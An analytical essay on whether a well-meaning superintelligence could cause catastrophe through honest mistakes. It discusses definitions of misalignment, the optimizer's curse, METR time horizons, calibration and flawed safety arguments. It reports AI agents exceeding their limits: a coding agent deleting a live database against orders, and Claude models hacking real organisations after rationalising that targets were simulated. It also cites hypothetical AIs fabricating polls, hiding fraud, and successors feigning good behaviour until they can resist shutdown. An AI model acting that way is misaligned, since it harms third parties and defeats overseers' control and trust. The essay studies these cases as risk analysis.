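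Shah and colleagues describe how training could produce this kind of wilful ignorance. Developers reward an AI for making money on the stock market and penalise it when they catch it insider trading. The AI may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent ones, and it would then pass any test of sincerity. But the training has rewarded undetected fraud, and some part of the AI may still be tracking whether it will get caught.

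Recklessness is harder to classify. Suppose the grid agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the line will burn out, and runs it at full load anyway. It knows about the risk but doesn't know that the harm will happen. Asking whether it would have acted differently with correct beliefs is misleading here. The agent would have stopped if someone had told it that the line would fail tonight, but a drunk driver would also have stopped if he had known that a child was in the road, and we wouldn't say he had only made a mistake about the child. The classification depends on whether the agent gave the risk the weight its designers would have given it. The agent was unlucky if they would have taken the same gamble, but if they would have been appalled, there was something wrong with what it cared about.

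A model's overconfidence may come from its training. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training on these scores always favours guessing over admitting ignorance. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* uses this to argue that language models make things up because they have learned the wrong goal, not because they lack ability. Its evidence is that patterns in a model's internal activity related to lying also appear when the model makes things up.

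If that is right, those models have some internal sign of uncertainty but guess anyway. The same training could also produce a model that has no such sign and is confident. Carlsmith's definition would separate the two, because only the model that guesses while uncertain clearly has a problem with its objectives. Shah and colleagues would call both misaligned, since both result from bad training. A reader of the essay objected that if "misalignment" covers everything a system does wrong, the term no longer identifies the new danger that made it worth studying, a machine that behaves as if it were hostile.

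Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment explicitly includes an AI that has come to believe honestly that a harmful action is good. In their example, an AI that helps to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints.

But this AI's beliefs differ between the story and the list of possible causes. In the story, it thinks people would agree with the plan "if they knew better". In the list, it knows that people would object even if they had all the relevant information. The harm could count as a mistake in the first case, because the AI is wrong about what informed people would want. In the second, it is knowingly overriding them. The fabricated polls count against it in either case, because they show that it knew it was deceiving people.

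How much risk remains after alignment therefore depends partly on how misalignment is defined. Developers who solved it in DeepMind's sense would also have dealt with convenient ignorance and overconfidence caused by bad training, while those who solved it only in Carlsmith's sense could still have an agent that was sincerely and dangerously overconfident.

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that dividing AI risk into accident and misuse leaves out structural causes such as competition between developers. He also argued that it makes a disaster sound like bad luck when the people responsible may have known the risk and gone ahead. His objection is more about people than machines, but human recklessness and an AI's honest mistake can contribute to the same event. For example, a company could put an AI it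 knew was unreliable in charge of a power grid, and the AI could then make an honest mistake. DeepMind's category of structural risks answers part of the objection, but it doesn't cover a single reckless developer, because changing that developer's behavior would have prevented the harm.

### Recent incidents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, which would be a mistake about what Lemkin wanted. It may have misread the state of the database and tried to repair it. Or its training to finish tasks may have outweighed the instruction, which would be a problem with its objectives. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked, but a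 language model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true. The public evidence doesn't show which of these three causes was responsible.

There is much more evidence about several break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of them. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises, they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. They behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

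- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, taking the machines for part of the exercise. It later noticed that the machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real, and stopped.
- **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. But it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine. The package ran on 15 real systems.
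- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. In each run, it eventually recognised that the system was real. It carried on every time.

The research model's behaviour comes closest to a plain mistake because it stopped when its belief changed, though Anthropic said even this model went further than it should have. Mythos 5 also held a false belief, but reached it in a suspicious way. It had the right answer, saw that this answer would mean stopping, and then found reasons to reject it. Those reasons also suggest it misjudged its own reliability, because it treated things it didn't recognise as evidence that the world was fake.

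Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, so any mistake must have been about permission. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says this assumption explains every run in which a model recognised that a system was real and kept going, so the model's beliefs in the other two runs are less clear. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that an older Claude model, whose description matches Opus 4.7, assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the test network. That model stopped only when researchers clearly told it that it didn't have permission. This suggests that it really did believe it had permission, though a more careful agent would have asked before attacking.

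Anthropic's classification of the incidents changed as it investigated. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, found biased reasoning to varying degrees across the incidents. According to Security Affairs, Anthropic also identified recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of a task.

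The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes in detail what the model seemed to believe. The model accidentally gave its target machine a duplicate network address, an error of execution that made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then found an outside organisation's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. It considered in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that the target was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

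This looks like a sincere false belief, and Anthropic was less concerned about it than about the other three incidents. Even if the belief was sincere, it's unclear whether the model should have considered the alternative more often. The evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not show everything that drives its behavior, and its answers to later questions show even less about what it believed at the time. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, though it has signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

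The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, also began with a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, but it is harder to explain as a mistake. Anthropic pointed out that its own models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had set them that goal, so on Carlsmith's definition the break-in looks misaligned. But METR's finding doesn't establish whether the agents thought they were allowed to break in.

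## Whether greater intelligence would end serious mistakes

The Claude models that broke into real companies held beliefs that a more capable system might have recognised as false. A superintelligence would probably know what year it was, and it would recognise the authorities that vouch for secure connections on the internet. The errors of present systems therefore can't establish premise 3, that a superintelligence will still make some serious mistakes. The premise needs a reason why mistakes would persist as ability grows.

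### The incompetence gap

One possible reason is that learning a skill may require making mistakes. A medical student can learn from books where every artery runs and still cut the wrong one in her first operation. She becomes a good surgeon by operating, getting things slightly wrong and adjusting. Philosophers call what she learned from books "knowing that" and what she gains from practice "knowing how". If know-how comes from failure, then an agent that is good at something has already failed at it or at something very similar.

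There is also always a harder task. A surgeon who can easily remove an appendix may move on to transplants, and a superintelligence that has cured the common diseases may move on to slowing ageing. Practice on the easier task helps with the harder one, but only so far, because nobody has practised the parts that are new.

Every agent has a range of tasks it does reliably and, beyond that, a range it can attempt but sometimes gets wrong. The distance between the two is its incompetence gap. Greater intelligence expands both ranges but does not necessarily close the gap. A learner driving slowly round an empty car park is less likely to crash than a racing driver trying to take a second off the lap record, even though the racing driver is far more skilled.

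Even a very low error rate can produce many errors if there are enough decisions. An engineer who made 1,000 important decisions in a career and got 1% of them seriously wrong would make ten serious mistakes. A superintelligence that made a billion such decisions and got one in a million seriously wrong would make a thousand.

This fallibility might not protect people from a takeover for long, though some find it reassuring because a machine that makes mistakes might also bungle the attempt. As the machine became more intelligent, it would make its mistakes on harder tasks. It might at first easily fail at wiping out humanity, but later be able to do it reliably. By then its mistakes would come in work that people couldn't follow, such as advanced physics, so they would have little chance of noticing an error before it did harm.

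A related claim is that an agent can be better at reaching its goals than at judging what will follow from reaching them. In the late 1920s, refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases, and chemists set out to find a safer one. They developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which solved that problem very well because they don't burn and barely react with anything. But because CFCs are so stable, they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight breaks them apart there, and the chlorine this releases destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

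The chemists were careful about safety, which was the purpose of their project. But they didn't understand the upper atmosphere, and designing a refrigerant didn't require them to. A superintelligence would need to understand much more than a chemist does about systems outside its immediate task, because it could change much more of the world before anyone had studied the effects.

### Knowledge, simulation and the vanishing of error

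The CFC case also supports the view that greater intelligence could prevent serious mistakes. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland used calculations and laboratory data to work out that CFCs endangered the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. An agent that had thought to ask about this danger, and had done the chemistry before CFCs were released, could have avoided the mistake.

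Theoretical knowledge reduces the number of failures needed to learn how to do something. Schools and accident reports, for example, let people learn from failures they didn't suffer themselves. Humanity's existing writing may contain a great deal of unused know-how, which a superintelligence could extract by reading all of it and thinking for the equivalent of a thousand years. People disagree about how far this can go. Someone who believes in the incompetence gap will say that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from people trying things and recording what happened, so there is no record to learn from when a task is radically new.

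Simulation might replace the missing trials by letting a superintelligence make its mistakes inside a computer. Ordinary forecasting fits a model directly to data, and the model may fail when conditions change. A superintelligence could instead fit a simulation made of millions of identical parts. Every water molecule obeys the same rules, so a simulation of a lake has few unknown quantities for its size and needs relatively little data to estimate them. The superintelligence could simulate atoms to learn how molecules behave, use those results to build simulations of cells that need less computation, and continue upward to people and societies.

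In the most optimistic version of this view, mistakes almost disappear above some extreme level of intelligence. The one exception it allows is that no agent can safely simulate a mind smarter than itself, because running the simulation would amount to building the mind. A wise agent would see this and take its time, since it would lose little by waiting a thousand years in a universe that may last for trillions of years.

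A simulation can show how a thing behaves, but an agent also needs to know what is actually there. The sister in the boiler story could have had a perfect simulation of the boiler described in the seller's papers. It would have shown that boiler to be safe, and the family would still have died, because they had a different boiler and she hadn't checked the serial number.

The optimistic view also doesn't cover the period before AI reaches the extreme level. If AI improves over years, the first superintelligence will be much closer to human ability than to perfection. Its abilities may also improve at different rates, so it may be a fine engineer but a poor strategist. An automated research process can improve coding quickly because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but judgments about whether a policy will make people's lives better take decades to check. Bostrom defines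 superintelligence as superiority over humans in nearly every field, and an AI could meet that definition while being only slightly better than people at foreseeing the consequences of its own work.

Another reply is that mistakes will continue but will not be serious. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that contained a gap, and he needed more than a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it. That mistake was at the limit of human ability, and it harmed nobody. Perhaps a superintelligence would get only its hardest problems wrong, and those would be problems it works out on paper. This is plausible for mathematics, but less so for an agent that people have asked to change the climate or the human body, because the hardest part of that work may be done on the actual climate or a living person.

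### Novelty and the limits of prediction

Much of this disagreement is about how often a superintelligence would have to rely on predictions that no amount of intelligence can make reliable. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially, are the clearest case. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If a superintelligence measures today's weather a thousand times more precisely, its forecast stays useful for only about twenty more days, because an error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Measuring a million times more precisely would add about forty days.

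Computation sets another limit. The rules for a collection of quantum particles may be short and perfectly known, but an exact description of just 300 particles with two states each can require 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scientists use approximations instead, and a superintelligence would find better ones. But an approximation works only where the details it leaves out don't matter, and a superintelligence could still misjudge which details matter.

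An agent can often manage an unpredictable system without forecasting it. A helmsman can stay on course without forecasting every wave, because he can see where the boat is heading and turn the wheel. Unpredictable systems cause trouble mainly when an action depends on a forecast and the agent can't correct the action afterwards.

Anyone who expects serious mistakes to vanish must therefore assume that a superintelligence can predict or correct the results of everything important it does, or that it can recognise the exceptions and leave them alone. To expect mistakes to persist, one has to assume that some worthwhile tasks have results it can't predict or correct, and that it will sometimes fail to notice this. The first assumption is more demanding because it has to hold every time. But the second implies only that *m*, the chance that a decision rests on a serious mistake in the formula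 *r* = *m* × *c* × *u*, is greater than zero, which is enough for the weak conclusion but gives little support to the strong one.

### The optimizer's curse

Searching through many plans for the best one can itself cause error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated, even when none of the estimates is biased.

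Their simplest example has three options, each worth exactly zero. The chooser estimates the value of each with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85 because it is the one with the highest error. If she chooses that option, she will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the result.

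The optimizer's curse weakens when some options are much better than others. With three options, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation. Their original paper had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, so two experts on overoptimistic estimates had underestimated the effect they were studying.

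A more realistic case has 100 plans whose true values vary. The true values and the estimation errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An estimate is the true value plus the error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan has an estimated value of about 3.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so the plan's true value is on average half its estimate, or about 1.8.

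A more powerful search makes the shortfall larger. With a million plans instead of 100, the best-looking one has an estimate of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. Searching harder still finds a better plan, but the agent overestimates that plan's value by almost twice as much as before.

A disappointing result need not be harmful, and in this example the agent has still made the best choice it could. The danger comes when whatever makes a plan harmful also makes it look good. Suppose an agent ranks 1,000 plans, and ten have a fatal flaw that its evaluation misses. The sound plans' scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the flawed plans score one point higher on average, perhaps because they leave out an expensive precaution whose purpose the agent doesn't understand. Only 1% of the plans are flawed, but a flawed plan ranks first in about 15% of searches. These numbers are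 made up, but they illustrate how searching for the best plan can also favor plans with flaws the evaluation misses.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior, meaning what the agent believed about such options before estimating them. In the example with 100 plans, where the prior mean is zero, the corrected value of a plan is its estimate multiplied by

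(variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = ½.

When the agent halves every estimate, its estimate for the best-looking plan drops from 3.5 to 1.8, which is what that plan is worth on average. This removes the bias but leaves the plans in the same order.

Discounting unreliable estimates can change which option ranks first when the agent knows some options better than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. The other nine held 45 each, but the commenter distorted their labels with random numbers, and the highest came out at 60. Someone who trusted the labels would take the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box held. Discounting the unreliable labels would lead them to the better box. An agent that compares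 familiar plans with untried ones faces the same choice, because it is more likely to greatly overestimate the untried ones.

The correction works only if the agent has the right prior and knows how large its errors tend to be. If it thinks the standard deviation of its errors is 0.5 when it is really 1, it multiplies its estimate by 0.8 instead of by ½ and expects about 2.8 from a plan worth 1.8. An agent can learn the size of its errors from experience with similar plans, but it has no such experience with a radically new plan. And if all 100 estimates rest on the same false theory of the climate, they may be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the error.

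Even with a perfect prior, the agent is right only on average. In the example with 100 plans, the plan it chooses is worse than the average plan about one time in a hundred. An agent that made the same kind of choice a million times would choose a worse-than-average plan about ten thousand times, even if it reasoned correctly every time.

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* disagreed about whether a superintelligence would escape the curse. One hoped that it would be better than a human at allowing for flaws in its own reasoning. Another expected the problem to be about as serious as it is for humans, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it, and a mind probably can't model itself completely. A superintelligence would certainly know about the curse and correct for it, but it would still need to know how wrong its estimates tend to be, which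 is hardest to know where it has the least experience.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Experiments on current models can at least show how errors change as ability grows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by doing the same wrong thing each time or by doing different things. They borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

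Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. If a model answers B on all thirty attempts, its error is entirely bias. If its answers vary among A, B, C and D, much of its error is variance. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least thirty attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On all of these, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions that led them to reason for longer or take more actions. Difficulty might explain this pattern, since harder questions need more reasoning. To check, they split the attempts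 at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

The results for model size were less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers described the latter trend as noisy. In another experiment, they trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

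Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make accidents a larger share of the remaining risk, but premise 3 concerns the number of serious mistakes, which that share doesn't determine. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, but it hardly ever goes wrong. The critique also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones, and that none of this supports predictions about superintelligence. A member of the research team agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured.

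*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that answers vary more when the reasoning is longer. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to reach only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could reach any of them. The extra variation would then come from how the questions work and would appear with any model.

The experiments also can't separate mistakes from misaligned goals. The researchers compare bias to misalignment, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. Both consistent and inconsistent errors can be honest mistakes, but inconsistent ones are easier to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts,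 and the bias stayed the same. A superintelligence could eliminate most of its random errors by checking its reasoning thousands of times, but if it relied on the same false belief each time, it would keep getting the same wrong answer. The researchers also note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

### Reliability on longer tasks

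METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete come closest to measuring the incompetence gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. To estimate both horizons, METR tests each agent on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

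The 50% horizon has grown very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the last figure could plausibly be from 170 to 729. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Models have therefore been improving at something that, according to premise 3, will never be perfect.

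METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons. If the two grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed and the gap widens. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is always a fifth of its 50% horizon. When the 50% horizon is five hours, the agent is fairly reliable on tasks of up to one hour. When it is 500 hours, the agent is fairly reliable on tasks of up to 100 hours, but it often succeeds and often fails on tasks that take between 100 and 500 hours.

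An 80% success rate is also very low for anything dangerous. On the kind of logistic curve METR uses, an agent with horizons of five hours and one hour would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about a minute and a half, and 99.9% only on tasks of about six seconds. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, which would mean that the six-second horizon also keeps doubling.

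At an agent's 50% horizon, whether it succeeds depends mostly on the task rather than on chance. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts wouldn't have helped with the tasks it always failed, but an agent that knew in advance which tasks those were could have declined them, sharply reducing its error rate without becoming more skilled.

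METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The results are therefore better evidence about software than about famine relief. A superintelligence might also learn differently from the systems METR tested. The growth in the horizons suggests that current errors don't reflect a fixed limit. But the gap between what agents can sometimes do and what they can do reliably has persisted, which is evidence against errors ending soon.

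### Calibration

An agent that knew which tasks it would fail could avoid them, even if it had a large incompetence gap. That takes good calibration, which means that about 90% of the things it believes with 90% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about horses can be perfectly calibrated about a race between ten of them by giving each a 10% chance, because exactly one of the ten will win.

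Hägele and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about calibration in current models. They asked the frontier models to state a probability for each possible answer, so a model could express uncertainty by spreading its probabilities across several answers. A model that gave the same probabilities on every attempt would have had zero variance, however inaccurate those probabilities were. On the questions that needed long reasoning, variance made up much of the error, so the stated probabilities must have changed between attempts. The probabilities from a single attempt would therefore have been a poor guide to how far a user should trust that attempt. This evidence doesn't measure how overconfident the models were, and it applies to models from 2025.

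Good calibration on average may also hide poor calibration where it matters most. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 judgements with 99% confidence and gets 990 right. Overall, it is perfectly calibrated. But if 980 of the judgements were about familiar matters and 20 were about something new, all ten errors could be among the 20, and the agent would have been right about new things only half the time. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because an agent searching for the best plan will tend to choose one from the category where it most overestimates how good plans are.

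A superintelligence could test itself far more thoroughly than a person can, and might be very well calibrated on anything it could practise. But even a flawless record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent has carried out *n* independent actions of some kind without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per action is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence that the chance is less than one in a million, the agent would need about three million successes in a row. It could collect those for landing aircraft, but not for releasing a new organism, because there is only one biosphere.

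## How a well-meaning superintelligence could cause a catastrophe

Most mistakes do limited damage because someone notices and corrects them. Premise 4 is that a superintelligence would make some mistakes that become catastrophes before anyone can correct them. For this to happen, it would have to take an irreversible step based on a false belief, and the error would have to go unnoticed until afterwards.

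### New technologies

Shah and colleagues think an AI's mistakes are most likely to cause severe harm in the military and in scientific research. Competition may lead people to deploy a military AI even though the stakes are extreme, and an AI doing research may develop a harmful technology without realising what it would do.

Their example of a harmful technology is mirror life. Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all its molecules reversed. According to Nielsen, some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. Researchers were working on some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity, until many of them jointly published a warning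 in *Science* and abandoned the work.

Suppose nobody had given that warning, and a friendly superintelligence made a mirror bacterium to produce long-lasting medicines. It believes the bacterium would starve outside the laboratory because it couldn't digest ordinary food. But some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and the bacterium can live on those. One cell escapes on a technician's shoe, and nobody can get it back.

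If the population doubles every day, it weighs a kilogram in total after about fifty days, spread thinly through soil that nobody is monitoring. Thirty days later, it weighs a million tonnes. The growth rate is invented, and real growth would slow as food ran out, but a population of anything that copies itself can be too small to notice for most of its history.

A smaller accident of this kind has already happened. Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues altered the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. As Nielsen mentions, they accidentally made a virus so lethal that it killed even vaccinated mice.

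The mirror-life researchers recognised the danger before anyone had built the organism, and a superintelligence might be better at this than they were. Whether it would ever face a danger it couldn't recognise in time depends partly on what technologies are possible. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some cheap, easily made technology could devastate civilisation, but nobody knows whether it is true. Nielsen argues that superintelligence could quickly uncover technologies that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, which would also leave less time to study each one.

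### Nitrogen and lithium

Physicists have twice had to predict whether a nuclear explosion would set off a reaction they didn't want. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that fusing nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, so a fusion reaction in the air would die out. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". By then the United States had exploded several atomic bombs.

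The other prediction was about Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 and produce tritium, which fuses easily. They treated lithium-7 as inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it too, producing much more tritium than they expected.

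The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the result was far outside the designers' margin for error. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The paper stresses that this was a serious experiment in a hard science, and that everyone involved knew the stakes were high.

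The physicists were right that the nitrogen reaction wouldn't spread, but wrong that lithium-7 would do nothing. That mistake killed a man and contaminated several islands. If they had been wrong about nitrogen, the first explosion could have killed everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Before running a dangerous experiment, a superintelligence would presumably calculate the risk. Ord and colleagues explain why the result could be far too low even if it followed correctly from the assumptions. The calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and that argument could be flawed.

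Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so its readers give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They also think that disaster would be unlikely even then, and put that chance at one in a thousand as well. The total is

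(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Lowering the report's own figure would therefore barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for disasters at particle accelerators. If the figure in the example fell from one in a billion to 10^−40, the total would still be about one in a million.

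An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions, but their model left out an important one. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

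The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted, though serious errors may be less common in physics.

A physics example shows how easily an argument can contain a flaw. Before the American particle collider RHIC began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

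The case for RHIC's safety turned out to have a flaw. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions. But people could only observe a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure, so the experiment had probably been safe.

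Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, the true figure could be much higher but hardly any lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk. They also argue that independent arguments help, in response to the objection that nobody could ever show that anything was safe if every argument might be flawed. For example, a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to worry, and the second and third would still apply if the ones before them failed.

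A superintelligence could use the same method more effectively. If it checked its argument so thoroughly that the chance of a flaw fell from one in a thousand to one in ten million, the total risk in the example would fall to about one in a billion. But its arguments would have to be independent, because three arguments that all treat lithium-7 as inert provide little more protection than one.

### A successor with different aims

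Christiano's list of ways an aligned AI could go wrong included building an unaligned AI by mistake. A friendly superintelligence might design a more capable successor to do its work better. It would then face its own control problem, and the method its makers had used might not work on a mind with a different design. If it wrongly believed that the successor shared its aims, it might give the successor enough power to resist being shut down. As Bostrom warned, the successor might behave well in tests until it had that power.

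A catastrophe could also start during testing. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a "father AI" that creates a "child AI", tests it and decides to terminate it, but the child resists. The child may then do harm deliberately, but the father's part in that harm would still be a mistake.

Bostrom argues that a friendly AI would want to keep its friendly goal, which would give it a strong reason to be careful about its successors. How much that would help depends on whether each generation gets better at checking the next. If every AI in a line has a 99% chance of passing on its aims intact, the chance that they survive fifty handovers is only about 60%. But if the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves with each handover, the total chance of failure stays below 2% however long the line continues. Nobody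 has evidence about which case is more realistic.

A friendly superintelligence could also decide not to build a successor, but that would be harder if less careful AIs were competing with it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect competition to push the first AI towards riskier ways of improving itself.

### The same error in many copies

Copies of an AI start with the same beliefs, including the same false ones, whereas two doctors who trained in different places will make some different mistakes. Suppose copies of a friendly superintelligence advise every health ministry in the world, and all of them believe that a new childhood vaccine is harmless when it actually makes children infertile. A ministry that asks for a second opinion gets it from another copy with the same false belief. Within three years, nearly every child has had the vaccine, and the first signs of infertility appear fifteen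 years later.

Copying can make advisers fail together without increasing the average number of mistakes. If a thousand independent advisers are each wrong 1% of the time, about ten will be wrong on a given question, and the chance that all of them are wrong is practically zero. If a thousand copies always agree and are wrong 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong at once. With independent advisers, some countries would turn down the vaccine, and their children would be unharmed.

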